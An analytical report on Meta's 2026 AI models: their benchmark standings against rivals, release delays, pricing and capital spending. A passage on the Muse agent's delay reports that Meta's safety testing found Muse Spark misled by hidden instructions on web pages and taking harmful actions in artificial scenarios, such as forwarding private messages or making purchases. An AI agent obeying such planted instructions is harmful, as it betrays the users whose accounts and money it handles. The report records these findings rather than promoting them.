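The best available evidence on writing is Arena's creative-writing ranking. Arena uses a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model to turn users' votes between pairs of answers into ratings. On the usual scale, a model rated R₁ should beat one rated R₂ with probability 1/(1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)).

Muse Spark again placed between the two Gemini models in the ranking published on 22 November (Arena, 2026). Maverick was 237th. New models had pushed all of them down since April without changing their relative order. The ranks exaggerate the differences in quality. Gemini 3 Pro, in 14th place, had a rating of 1,484, and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 1,525. Under the rating formula, voters would prefer Claude Fable 5.2 to Gemini 3 Pro only about 56% of the time.

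Muse Spark also trailed Claude Opus 4.6, which ranked seventh and was Anthropic's best public model when Muse Spark launched. The OpenAI results are harder to reconcile with the Times report, because GPT-5.1 ranked 83rd at its high reasoning setting and GPT-5.2 ranked 145th, both well below Muse Spark. OpenAI's models may have done better on Meta's writing tests, since voters on a public site tend to judge short pieces by taste, while a company might care more about whether a summary is accurate or an email follows instructions.

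### SemiAnalysis's harsher verdict

The research firm SemiAnalysis was less impressed than the testing companies. In *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026) wrote that Muse Spark trailed DeepSeek V4 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, both open-weight models from Chinese companies, on most benchmarks. If they are right, Meta spent billions of dollars on a closed model that was worse than ones anybody could soon download. Kan and colleagues suggested that Muse Spark could count as a step backward for Meta relative to its competitors, because Llama 3 and 3.1 had been the best open-weight models when they came out.

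Epoch AI's scores do not support the comparison with the Chinese models. Muse Spark scored 152.6, ahead of Kimi K2.6 at 151.0 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 149.2. Its lead over Kimi is well within the margin of error, but its lead over DeepSeek is more convincing. Someone mainly interested in coding agents, where Muse Spark was weakest, could reasonably rank it lower than Epoch does. Both Chinese models came out after 8 April, Kimi K2.6 by 12 days and DeepSeek V4 Pro by 16, so a Meta executive deciding whether to launch could not have compared Muse Spark with either.

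There is stronger evidence for the charge of regression. Llama 3.1 405B scored 129.0 on Epoch's scale when Meta released it in July 2024, one point below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time. Muse Spark was four points below GPT-5.4 and six below GPT-5.4 Pro, OpenAI's most capable public model when Muse Spark came out. Meta was therefore further from the frontier with Muse Spark than it had been two years earlier, although much closer than with Maverick, which was almost 12 points behind.

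Even so, Kan and colleagues were optimistic about Meta. They argued that its rate of improvement mattered more than its position in April. They thought a newly rebuilt team was bound to have setbacks, and that Meta was on course to have excellent data, researchers and computing. For example, about 3,000 of its engineers were to work full-time on making tasks for reinforcement learning. The analysts thought Meta might overtake Google within six months, but did not expect it to match OpenAI or Anthropic before the end of 2026 even if things went well.

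The scores up to April only partly support this argument. Meta gained 19.5 points on Epoch's scale between Maverick and Muse Spark, while the frontier was advancing by about 14 points a year, so Meta was catching up. But part of the gain probably came from Meta's switch to a reasoning model. DeepSeek's score rose by 6.6 points when it made the same switch from V3 to R1, which were released less than a month apart. If reasoning helped Meta by a similar amount, the rest of its gain was about 13 points, roughly the pace of the frontier. Meta can't repeat that switch, so the jump to Muse Spark is a poor guide to the speed of its later progress.

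Kan and colleagues based their forecast mostly on what Meta was putting into its models, which is a sensible way to predict future quality but weak evidence about the model of April 2026. They themselves wrote that Meta's laboratory was "still basically at step 1".

### Working back to the March tests

These results are all for the model Meta released in April. The Times's sources described how an earlier version performed on tests that Meta kept private. The public scores can still narrow down what that version was like.

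Avocado may have hardly changed between March and its release. On SciCode and in creative writing, the finished model was still between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3. If coding and writing counted for most of the score in Meta's internal tests, the sources' placement could have been accurate on both dates. The higher overall scores would then come from skills the sources did not mention, such as following instructions or answering science questions.

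The other possibility is that the model improved. Outside tests can't measure the improvement without a score for the March version, but a very large improvement is unlikely. The first Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro are eight points apart on Epoch's scale, or about seven months of progress at the frontier. To go from barely better than Gemini 2.5 to level with Gemini 3, Avocado would have needed to gain nearly all eight points in four weeks. Post-training can produce fast gains, as DeepSeek's R1 suggests, but Avocado had already had about ten weeks of it. The March version was therefore probably much closer to Gemini 3 than to Gemini 2.5, if it was the same model that Meta later released.

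Meta's private tests may also have suited its purposes better than public benchmarks. Public benchmark questions can end up in training data, whereas a company can keep its own questions private and base them on the work it wants its products to do. A model could match Gemini 3 Pro on public benchmarks and still fall short on the company's own tests. Outsiders can't tell whether that happened with Avocado because they haven't seen Meta's questions or the scores.

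## Meta's later releases and delays

In June 2026, two months after Muse Spark came out, Meta delayed a release again. 鲍's article *再度推迟发布，Meta继续在“AI泥潭”挣扎*, whose title places Meta in an "AI quagmire", linked the new delay to Behemoth's the year before. Mark Zuckerberg had proposed a different way to judge the lab in January, when he told investors that its first models would show a "rapid trajectory". Meta's releases from April to November are a fair test of both views.

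### Three months without an API

The new delay affected the Muse Spark API for outside developers. Meta had first planned to release it with the model in April, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. Two days after the model's launch, Alexandr Wang said on X that the API was coming soon. Meta then postponed it to May because testing had exposed bugs and the company needed to build more infrastructure. It later moved the date to June, but the source for these details gives no reason for the second postponement.

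On 2 June Meta still had no launch date for the API, according to Reuters' *Meta repeatedly pushes back new AI model release for developers, WSJ says* (2026). A Meta spokesperson said that some early partners were testing the API and that the company looked forward to releasing it that month. Meta instead opened it as a public preview on 9 July, 13 weeks after Muse Spark's release.

The API delay was therefore about four times as long as Avocado's. It attracted less attention, perhaps because ordinary users could already talk to the model for free. But it mattered to Meta, which was under pressure to earn revenue from AI. Zuckerberg had told investors that businesses were asking for API access every week.

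The reported causes are weak evidence about the model's quality. Selling access to a model requires handling billing, usage limits, abuse and sudden surges in demand, and Meta had little experience with this. The Meta Model API was its first paid access to its models, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*, so bugs and missing infrastructure are plausible problems.

When the API opened, it offered an updated model, Muse Spark 1.1. Willison (2026), a developer who had a few days of early access, called version 1.1 the first Spark model with an API, and Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* still lists no public API for the April version. So most outside developers never got to build on the model Meta had called Avocado. Meta may have decided to wait for the better model instead of opening an API for one it was about to replace, but neither the Journal's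 sources nor Meta's spokesperson said so.

### Three Muse Spark updates in eight weeks

Meta designed Muse Spark 1.1 for agents. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) describes a model that can operate a computer, divide a project among several copies of itself and keep track of up to a million tokens, about four times as many as before. Axios' *Meta updates its Spark model, releases developer version* (2026) notes that OpenAI and SpaceXAI released faster models the same week.

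Artificial Analysis gave the new version 51 points, compared with 43 for the first Muse Spark on the same tests. Some of the largest gains were in coding, one of the weaknesses the Times's sources had named in March. Its score on SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, rose from 52% to 58%. That was the third-best result of any model tested and above the 56% Gemini 3 Pro had scored the previous November. If the sources were right in March that Avocado trailed Gemini 3.0 in coding, Meta had caught up within four months, at least on this test.

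By then Gemini 3.0 was an outdated target. Weiss (2026), in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*, noted that Meta had compared Muse Spark 1.1 with older OpenAI and Anthropic models but not their latest ones, which ranked above it on at least one coding leaderboard. Artificial Analysis scored it nine points below the leader, Claude Fable 5.

The model also made up answers less often, with its hallucination rate on a test of factual knowledge falling from 73% to 38%. This came from declining more questions rather than from better knowledge, since the share it answered correctly fell slightly, from 45% to 41%. The change is an improvement for users, but it is easier for a lab to achieve than better knowledge.

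The other attraction of Muse Spark 1.1 was its low price. Meta charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. Artificial Analysis estimated that an average task in its index cost $0.26 with Muse Spark 1.1 and $0.89 with GPT-5.4, which had the same score.

Two more updates followed, each about four weeks after the last. In early August, Muse Spark 1.2 scored 54, seven points behind Claude Opus 5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026). Most of the gain came from office work such as preparing presentations, which had been one of Muse Spark's weakest areas in April. Version 1.2 ranked fifth in this area among the models tested.

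Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September. The public version scored 61, and a version available only to Meta's partners scored 62. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) was headlined "Meta reaches the frontier". The leading model, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 66, five points more than the public version. The first Muse Spark had also been five points behind the leader in April.

Still, the partner version of Muse Spark 1.3 trailed only Anthropic's models on the index, which briefly put Meta ahead of Google and OpenAI. In the spring, Kan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis had predicted that Meta might overtake Google within six months but would not match OpenAI before the end of the year. Meta did overtake Google in that time, but it also passed OpenAI for at least a few weeks.

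The lead was unlikely to last. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reported that Google and Anthropic released new models or updates the same week and that OpenAI announced it would soon release Astra.

Meta released an image generator, Muse Image, on 7 July. Quartz (2026) reported that in Meta's own tests it ranked below OpenAI's GPT Image 2 overall but ahead of Google's Nano Banana 2 at editing photos. Muse Image let Meta do work in-house that it had been paying Midjourney and Black Forest Labs to do. Weiss wrote that Meta released Muse Video on the same day, but according to Quartz, Meta said the video model was still in development and gave no release date.

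### Muse Glimmer and the return to open weights

On 10 August Meta released Muse Glimmer, its first open-weight model since Llama 4. It has 30 billion parameters, compared with Maverick's 400 billion, and can run on a single high-end graphics processor. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes it as a model for running agents on a user's own machine, which saves money and keeps documents private. Meta distilled it from Muse Spark.

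The license is more generous than any Llama license. Meta used Apache 2.0, which places almost no restrictions on commercial use, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026). The model scored 35 points on the index, while Maverick scored 14 on the same version. It roughly matched Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with 33 times as many parameters, but scored three points below Qwen3.6 27B, a slightly smaller Chinese model.

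Muse Glimmer had weaknesses that mattered for its intended use. It scored 953 on a rating of office tasks, below the human baseline of 1,000 and Qwen3.6 27B's 1,141. Its hallucination rate was 82%, compared with 49% for Qwen. However, it beat Qwen by seven points at using software tools. This gave developers who wanted a small model that was good at conversation with tools a reason to choose Meta's, but Meta had not regained the position it held among open models with Llama 3.

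The release came with a 6,500-word essay in which Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and that the United States needed open models better than China's. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*, suggested that Meta was also trying to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Siegler (2026), in *Meta’s Complicated AI Context*, described the change as a quick pivot back to openness once it had become fashionable again.

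Meta also said it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model. It seems to have kept this promise in some form, because by 9 November Artificial Analysis was covering a model called Muse Spark Open. The plan makes the biological risk that Wang cited in June look less decisive, since only two months later Meta was prepared to release the weights of a more capable model than the one he had been talking about. Meta may have found better safeguards in the meantime or removed dangerous knowledge from the open version. Either would mean that the risk was only a reason to delay releasing the weights.

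### Why the Muse agent was late

Meta also released its Muse agent later than it had intended. In September, the month of the release, Zuckerberg attributed the delay to safety, whereas the Times's sources had blamed Avocado's delay on weak test results.

The safety explanation has good documentary support, although it also makes Meta look better than saying the model didn't work. Meta's April safety report had found that hidden instructions misled Muse Spark more often than they misled its main rivals, and that the model often took harmful actions in artificial scenarios. Meta considered both problems less urgent because its assistant could not yet act for users.

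If someone gives an agent access to email and a bank card, hidden instructions on a malicious web page might get it to forward private messages or buy something, not just give a bad answer. Meta would have been reckless to launch the agent without reducing these failures, and it had evidently been working on them. When it released Muse Spark 1.1 in July, Meta reported strong resistance to hidden instructions, but the launch post gave no figure to compare with April's.

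Wang told David Senra that version after version fell short of the lab's list of required abilities, which sounds more like a performance problem than a safety problem.

The two explanations overlap more than they seem to. An assistant that books the wrong flight has both failed at its task and harmed its user. Some of the standards on the lab's list may well have covered such mistakes, or whether the agent asks before spending money. I suspect the agent was late both because it was unreliable and because unreliability is dangerous in a product that acts on its own. Avocado's poor coding was mainly an embarrassment because the model launched as a chatbot.

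The evidence for the two delays also comes from different kinds of sources. Unnamed people explained Avocado's delay, and Meta never confirmed their account. The agent's delay was explained by the chief executive, who knew far more than any leaker but had an interest in how the delay looked. Meta also seems to have applied a stricter standard to the agent. It released Muse Spark with weaknesses it openly admitted, but by Wang's account it held the agent until every item on the list had passed.

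The delay does not appear to have hurt Meta's agent. In late August, when it was known as Hatch, Siegler was still skeptical of it because Meta had recently struggled to build products that people liked. Within weeks, the agent was the most downloaded free app on Apple's chart.

### Muse Wonder, the larger model

The March coverage of Avocado's delay had already named its successor, Watermelon. That model came out on 12 October as the Muse Wonder series, according to 凤凰网's *Meta告别AI模型水果代号* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report. Developers could use Muse Wonder through the API, while the stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, was available only to subscribers of Muse Code, Meta's coding tool.

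Meta trained both at Prometheus, its gigawatt-scale data center, using larger base models than it had for Muse Spark. Six months after calling Muse Spark a small first step, Meta had produced the bigger model it promised.

Meta's launch post also describes an experiment on the effect of the extra size, which compared Muse Spark 1.3 with Muse Wonder Full at several levels of reasoning effort. At each level, researchers plotted the score on tasks that post-training had targeted against the score on untargeted tasks. Both models did better on the untargeted tasks when they reasoned for longer. But Wonder Full scored higher on them than the Spark results would have predicted from its scores on the targeted tasks. Meta's explanation is that a stronger base model generalizes more widely from post-training.

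If this is right, it helps explain Avocado's problems. Muse Spark could match Gemini 3 Pro on many published benchmarks and still disappoint staff who used it for their own software, because its small base model limited how well its training carried over to other tasks. However, Meta chose which tasks to put in each group and compared only its own models.

Chen (2026), in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*, reported that Wonder Full scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis index, an outside benchmark, level with Claude Sonnet 5.5, three points above GPT-6 Astra and two below Claude Opus 5.5. LeMagIT (2026), in *Muse Wonder et Wonder Full*, also considered the models competitive on paper, but thought that their pricing and Meta's lack of support for business customers held them back.

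Meta had built its reputation that summer on being nearly as good as the leaders for much less money, but Muse Wonder cost $4 per million input tokens, more than three times as much as Muse Spark. Artificial Analysis later put its cost at $6.95 per task, compared with $6.24 for GPT-6 Astra and $1.27 for GPT-6.1 Sol, both of which scored at least 11 points higher on the newest version of the index.

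Meta returned to low prices in November with Muse Ember, which scored 36 at a cost of $0.14 per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). Claude Haiku 5.5 got the same score for almost three times as much. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3 (Max)* also gives a score of 36 for that earlier Meta model, at $2.39 per task, so Meta had cut the cost of that level of performance by a factor of 17 in about two months. Ember is weaker on factual knowledge than similar models and declines to answer 64% of factual questions.

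### Was delay a pattern?

Four of Meta's AI launches missed their dates badly enough to become news, over a period of about 18 months.

| Launch | Outcome | Explanation | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behemoth | Never released | Engineers struggled to improve it | Unnamed people |
| Avocado | About three weeks late | It trailed rivals in tests | Unnamed people |
| Muse Spark API | About three months late | Bugs and missing infrastructure | Unnamed people |
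| Muse agent | Released in September 2026 | Safety | Zuckerberg |

Meta repeatedly set dates it could not keep, but a single underlying weakness did not necessarily cause all four delays. Behemoth and Avocado had problems with the models themselves, and they ended very differently. The API had an ordinary software engineering problem, and the agent raised risks that a chatbot does not.

The record of delays is also skewed, because people rarely leak that a project is on schedule. After the API opened on 9 July, Meta released a new version of its main model every four to six weeks until mid-October. Some of these releases may also have missed internal targets, but a lab that had serious trouble finishing models could not have kept up that pace.

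Avocado's delay best fits the case against Meta, because it came so soon after Behemoth's, reportedly for a similar reason. By the autumn, it looked more like the last difficulty a new team had with its first model. There is no sign in the later record that Meta again held back a language model for months because it was not good enough.

### Meta and the leaders at the end of 2026

Zuckerberg's "rapid trajectory" is hard to check because Artificial Analysis changed its index repeatedly during the year. Each row in this table compares two models on the same version of the index, but different rows may use different versions.

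| Date | Meta's model | Leading model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Muse Spark, 52 | Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, 57 | 5 |
| July | Muse Spark 1.1, 51 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | 9 |
| August | Muse Spark 1.2, 54 | Claude Opus 5, 61 | 7 |
| September | Muse Spark 1.3, 61 | Claude Fable 5.1, 66 | 5 |
| Mid-October | Muse Wonder Full, 56 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | 2 |
| Late October, version 5 | Muse Wonder Full, 50 or less | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | 8 or more |
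| November, version 5 | Muse Wonder, 44 | 58 or more | 14 or more |

The summer figures come closest to measuring progress fairly. In June, Artificial Analysis gave agent tasks much more weight in its score, half of which now came from office work, command-line tasks and a test of banking tools (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The change hurt the first Muse Spark, which was weak at such work and now scored 43 to GPT-5.4's 51.

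By September, Meta's score had risen from 43 to 61, a gain of 18 points in five months, while the best score had risen from 51 to 66. Part of Meta's gain came from a change to the automatic grading in August. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the change raised Muse Spark 1.2 by 2.7 points, more than any other model, and moved most models by less than a point. Without it, Meta would probably have gained 15 or 16 points. Meta was improving very quickly, as Zuckerberg had said it would, but so were its competitors, and it closed only a small part of the gap.

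The autumn figures look much worse for Meta. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5, which has harder tests of coding and scientific work and bases 60% of the score on private questions or hidden answers. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI held the first five places, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 50 points, so Wonder Full scored 50 at most. Two weeks earlier, Wonder Full had been ahead of GPT-6 Astra, which scored 57 on version 5.

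The scores only weakly support the suspicion, natural after Llama 4, that Meta's models did well on the old index because they had been trained for its public questions. Muse Spark 1.3's partner version fell from 62 in September to 36 on version 5, but GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, also fell, from 60 to 32. Muse Wonder Full had the best result of any model on one part of the new index, a test of reading long professional documents. A more likely explanation for the lower scores is that version 5 includes more of the work Anthropic and OpenAI are best at, such as long coding and research tasks.

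Later releases widened the gap again. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on 28 October, so the top score was by then at least 58. In mid-November GPT-6.2 Astra came second, behind Claude Fable 5.2, and Gemini 4 Neon improved slightly on Carbon. The standard Muse Wonder scored 44, two points behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and at least 14 behind the leader. Meta released the cheaper Muse Ember in November, but nothing stronger than Muse Wonder.

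Version 5 spreads models further apart, so the gap of 14 points isn't directly comparable with April's gap of five. The best open-weight model was three points behind the leader on the previous version and 12 behind on version 5. If April's gap grew by the same factor, it would be about 20 points on version 5, and Meta would be somewhat closer to the leader now than it was then. I wouldn't rely much on this estimate, since it's based on one model and how much a gap grows depends on which skills a model lacks.

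Counting the companies ahead of Meta, instead of comparing points, avoids the problem. In April, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had better models than Meta. The same three were ahead in late November, possibly joined by Moonshot, depending on where Wonder Full falls between 44 and 50. Although Meta had no finished model in January, it improved about as fast as the best laboratories during the year and ended in roughly the same position as in April.

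凤凰网, citing Business Insider's sources, reported that Meta also decided in November to stop giving its models fruit code names because they no longer suited its ambition to build frontier AI.

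## What the spending figures show

Reuters' report on Avocado's delay also mentioned Meta's plan to spend $115–135 billion in 2026. Most of that money was for later models and other uses, and Meta had spent very little of it by the time Avocado was supposed to be ready, so the sum does not show what Avocado cost.

### How the plan grew

Meta (2026) reported on 28 January that its capital expenditure in 2025 was $72.22 billion. This figure covers purchases of property and equipment, plus principal repayments on finance leases, which work much like buying equipment on credit. On the same measure, Meta spent $39.2 billion in 2024, so its spending had already risen by 84% in a year.

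Meta changed its 2026 forecast three times. The table shows each range as an increase over 2025.

| Date | Range | Low end | Midpoint | High end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | $115–135 billion | +$42.8 billion (59%) | +$52.8 billion (73%) | +$62.8 billion (87%) |
| 29 April | $125–145 billion | +$52.8 billion (73%) | +$62.8 billion (87%) | +$72.8 billion (101%) |
| 29 July | $130–145 billion | +$57.8 billion (80%) | +$65.3 billion (90%) | +$72.8 billion (101%) |
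| 21 October | $135–145 billion | +$62.8 billion (87%) | +$67.8 billion (94%) | +$72.8 billion (101%) |

Fortune (2026) described the high end of the January plan as nearly double the 2025 figure, which is fair, but the midpoint was 73% above that figure.

Meta gave investors some warning in October 2025, when Susan Li, its chief financial officer, said that spending would grow by a "notably larger" dollar amount in 2026 than in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as ‘Superintelligence’ Drive Accelerates*. That implied a total of more than $100 billion. Analysts were then forecasting $97 billion, apparently for capital expenditure, according to Newsday. Even the low end of Meta's January plan was $18 billion higher.

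Meta (2026) attributed the April increase mainly to higher component prices and, "to a lesser extent," to data centers for future years. If so, more than half of the extra $10 billion at the midpoint would buy no additional computing. On the earnings call, Li gave a different reason, saying that Meta had "continued to underestimate our compute needs", as quoted by Fortune (2026). Meta may have been paying more for each machine and also wanting more of them. Neither explanation involves Avocado's test results.

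Meta's actual spending started slowly, falling from $22.14 billion in the previous quarter to $19.84 billion in the first. It rose to $31.08 billion in the second quarter (Meta, 2026) and $34.9 billion in the third (Gerut, 2026, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). The nine-month total of $85.8 billion was already more than Meta spent in all of 2025. To reach even the low end of its latest range, Meta would have to spend another $49 billion in the fourth quarter, 41% more than in the third. If deliveries or construction run late, some of that spending will slip into 2027.

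### When the money becomes usable computing

Wallace (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg spent years building on Apple’s terms* that Zuckerberg said in October that a one-gigawatt AI data center costs $50–60 billion to build and roughly $15 billion a year to operate. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. At those construction costs, the whole January plan would pay for between 1.9 and 2.7 gigawatts, while Meta designed its Hyperion site in Louisiana to grow to five gigawatts.

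Turning this money into a model takes a long time. Meta has to secure land and electricity, put up a building, install and connect the chips, and test the system before a large training run can begin. Chips for a finished building may be working within months, but a new site usually takes a year or more. Pre-training and post-training then add several months.

Avocado's pre-training was over by 20 January, the date of Megan Fu's memo. If Meta spent evenly through the first quarter, it had spent about $4.4 billion by then, or 3.5% of the midpoint of its January plan. Using 4 February, when the memo became public, as the cutoff raises this to $7.7 billion, or 6%. Most of what Meta bought in those weeks would have arrived too late to help with pre-training.

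New chips could still have helped with post-training, which continued after January. But by the end of March, a week before the launch, Meta had spent only 16% of the midpoint of its forecast spending range, and part of that paid for buildings.

Meta's accounts suggest that much of the new equipment was still idle or unfinished in the summer. Companies generally start to depreciate an asset, or spread its cost over its useful life, once it is ready for use. The average value of Meta's property and equipment was 13% higher in the second quarter than in the first, but depreciation and amortization rose by only 6%. Meta could have been buying equipment faster than it could put it to use, but a larger share of buildings, which depreciate more slowly than chips, would have a similar effect.

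It would be fairer to compare Avocado with the $111 billion that Meta spent in 2024 and 2025. Critics can reasonably ask why Meta was behind after spending that much. However, Meta used the machines it bought for many things besides Avocado, and it also rented computing from cloud companies, which does not count as capital expenditure. Meta has never disclosed how much computing the model took, so nobody outside the company can calculate what Avocado cost.

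Muse Wonder is a better test of whether larger data centers produce better models, because Meta trained it at Prometheus. But Meta probably paid for much of that site before 2026. The full effect of the 2026 budget should appear in models that Meta releases in 2027 or later.

### Advertising, pay and Scale AI

Meta said in January that the growth in spending would support its "Meta Superintelligence Labs efforts and core business", but did not say how much would go to each. The core business is advertising, which brought in 98% of Meta's revenue in 2025. The AI systems that choose which posts and ads to show to about 3.6 billion people a day need many chips.

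Small improvements in these systems are valuable. If an advertiser pays $1 per click and 1% of viewers click, a thousand views earn Meta $10. If a better system finds more interested viewers and raises the rate to 1.1%, those views earn $11. A 1% increase in Meta's 2025 advertising revenue would be worth almost $2 billion. A data center used for these systems can pay for itself even if Meta's chatbot remains worse than ChatGPT.

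Salaries and stock awards, including the famous pay packages, are operating expenses and are not part of the $115–135 billion in capital spending. Meta expected operating expenses to total $162–169 billion in 2026, including rented cloud computing, the cost of running data centers, and depreciation. Adding the two ranges would count some money twice, because depreciation is capital spending that Meta charges against profit over several years.

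The pay packages are also small compared with spending on data centers. SemiAnalysis put a typical offer at $200 million over four years. If all of TBD Lab's roughly 100 employees had received that much, which is very unlikely, the packages would have cost Meta $5 billion a year, or 4% of the January plan's midpoint.

Meta bought its $14.3 billion stake in Scale AI in June 2025. Meta's accounts for that quarter list $15.1 billion of purchases of "non-marketable equity investments" on a separate line from property and equipment, so the deal is not part of the $72.22 billion for 2025 or the plan for 2026.

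In other ways, capital expenditure understates Meta's commitments. *Zuckerberg admits Meta spent $200B on AI without knowing it would work* (Dina, 2026) cited a Nikkei study that put the company's off-balance-sheet debt at about $420 billion, including $27 billion for one data center in Louisiana. Companies can finance a building through a partner and pay for its use over many years, so little of the cost appears as capital expenditure at the start.

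### Share prices

Meta's share price moved sharply on several days in 2026, but each time investors had more than one piece of news to consider.

| Date | News about models or spending | Meta's shares | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Meta released Muse Spark | Up 6.5% | The whole market rose strongly |
| 29 April | Meta raised its spending range to $125–145 billion | Down more than 6% after hours | Daily users fell slightly from the previous quarter |
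| 29 July | Free cash flow fell by 91% | Down 4.2% after hours | Net income fell by 14%, and Meta took $2.4 billion in legal charges |
| 21 October | Meta narrowed the range to $135–145 billion | Up more than 5% after hours | Revenue beat forecasts, but a legal settlement reduced profit |

The figure for the April spending increase comes from WTOP (2026), the July figure from Fortune (2026) and the October figure from Gerut. The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026) reported an October rise of as much as 7%.

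Bowman (2026), in *Meta hurt by Iran and Russia*, noted on 30 April that Meta's shares had trailed the Nasdaq index so far that year. The delay, the January spending plan and the launch of Muse Spark all fall within that period, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the Times report.

Analysts often try to remove the effect of the wider market from a single day's move. If a stock usually moves β times as much as the market, they subtract β times the market's return from the stock's return. For example, suppose the market rose by 3% on the day of the launch and Meta's β was 1.2. The market would then account for 3.6 points of Meta's 6.5% gain, and only 2.9 points would be left for news about Meta. (These values are illustrative.)

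Even the remainder would be a poor measure of Muse Spark's quality. The Times had led investors to expect nothing before May, so some of the gain may have been relief about the date. Few investors could have tested the model properly within a few hours. The share price also reflects decades of expected profit, and nearly all of Meta's profit currently comes from advertising. A bad model could push the shares up if investors thought Zuckerberg would spend less as a result.

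The fall on 29 April is harder to dismiss, because Meta's results came out after the market closed, but its size is odd. At the share price before the July results, about $586, a 6% fall would have reduced Meta's market value by roughly $90 billion, nine times the increase in the midpoint of the spending range. Investors were probably worried about what the increase implied for later years, or about something else in the results. In October the shares rose even though Meta had again raised the low end of its range and free cash flow had turned negative.

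### The check Zuckerberg wrote before seeing the models

On the October podcast with John Collison, Zuckerberg said that at the end of 2025 Meta was about to "write this check" for $100 billion or $200 billion, and that he had asked Alexandr Wang, "are you sure this is going to work?" Dina, citing Bloomberg, reported that Wang replied that it was not clear at all. Wang said that companies make decisions of this size "long before there's proof points" and called this "the opposite of Lean Startup", a method in which founders test an idea cheaply before spending much on it.

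Witman called Zuckerberg's figure off the cuff, and the range is too wide to be much of a budget. The lower number is close to the January plan, and the higher one may include later years. Dina's headline overstates Meta's spending at $200 billion. Meta's capital expenditure from the start of 2025 to September 2026 was $158 billion, and much of that was for the core business. But Dina was right that investors cannot check the larger number. Alphabet, Google's parent company, disclosed $811 billion of contracted future spending, while Meta has published no comparable total.

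According to Zuckerberg, executives settled on roughly this scale of spending while Avocado was still in pre-training, so the budget was not a response to the model's results. They knew somewhat more by 28 January, when Meta announced the plan, because the lab had delivered its first models internally that month. Meta did not cut the plan after the disappointing tests in March.

A company has a reason to order data centers before it has a good model, because if it waits, it will have nowhere to train the next one. Whether building early makes sense also depends on what the data centers are worth if the models fail. Suppose they cost C, are worth V to Meta if its models succeed, and are worth S to its advertising business if the models fail. Building them then makes sense if the probability of success is higher than (C − S)/(V − S).

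In a hypothetical example, Meta spends $100 billion on AI and gets $200 billion of value if it succeeds. If it fails, but the advertising business can still get $60 billion of value from the data centers, Meta needs a 29% chance of success to break even. If the advertising business can get only $20 billion, Meta needs a 44% chance. Much of the dispute over Meta's actual spending is about how much the data centers would be worth to the advertising business.

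Li seems to have thought that S was well below the cost. According to Wang, she warned him that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". If advertising could easily have absorbed all the new capacity, a bad model would have been embarrassing but not a financial disaster. Zuckerberg seems to have taken the danger seriously too. According to Dina, he told Wang that Li had scared him a little. A chief financial officer may exaggerate a danger to get colleagues' attention, but Li's warnings are still evidence against the claim that Meta could not lose.

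### Was the spending justified?

Critics say Meta spent more than almost any other company and still trailed. Zuckerberg partly supported this view in July when, according to Dina, he told staff that agent development had not accelerated as expected and that the company's bets had not come to fruition. His assessment was soon outdated, as the successful Muse agent came out two months later.

The financial criticism is stronger. Meta's free cash flow, the money left after operating costs and capital expenditure, was $43.6 billion for all of 2025, $784 million in the second quarter of 2026 and minus $2.1 billion in the third. Higher capital spending accounts for all of the second-quarter fall from a year earlier, since operations brought in $6.3 billion more cash. Long-term debt rose from $58.7 billion to $83.7 billion in the first half of 2026. According to the Straits Times, Meta was also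 planning a new class of non-voting stock to raise cash.

Defenders reply that the advertising business is paying for AI and benefiting from it. Debra Aho Williamson, an analyst quoted by Newsday in October 2025, called the spending "absolutely massive" but thought 26% revenue growth showed that AI was working in Meta's ad products. Sharma and Kyal (2026), writing for S&P Global in August, also credited AI with improving ad targeting and keeping people on Meta's apps longer. In the first quarter of 2026, Meta showed 19% more ads than a year earlier and charged 12% more for each, and revenue rose 33%.

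Those first-quarter results are good evidence that Meta's core business was healthy, but they don't support the case for Muse Spark, which came out after the quarter ended. They also don't show how much of the growth came from AI, and about four percentage points of it came from exchange rates. Even if older AI systems produced the growth, a much larger budget may not produce proportionally more. Revenue growth slowed to 28% in the second quarter and 26% in the third, while capital spending kept climbing. It is too early to count the slowdown against the new data centers, since many were not yet running.

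Zuckerberg said "Our investments are paying off" in the third-quarter results that Meta (2026) published in October. Operating income was down 37% from a year earlier, mostly because of a legal settlement. Without that charge it would have been $22.9 billion, according to Gerut, which is 12% more than a year earlier, though revenue grew more than twice as fast.

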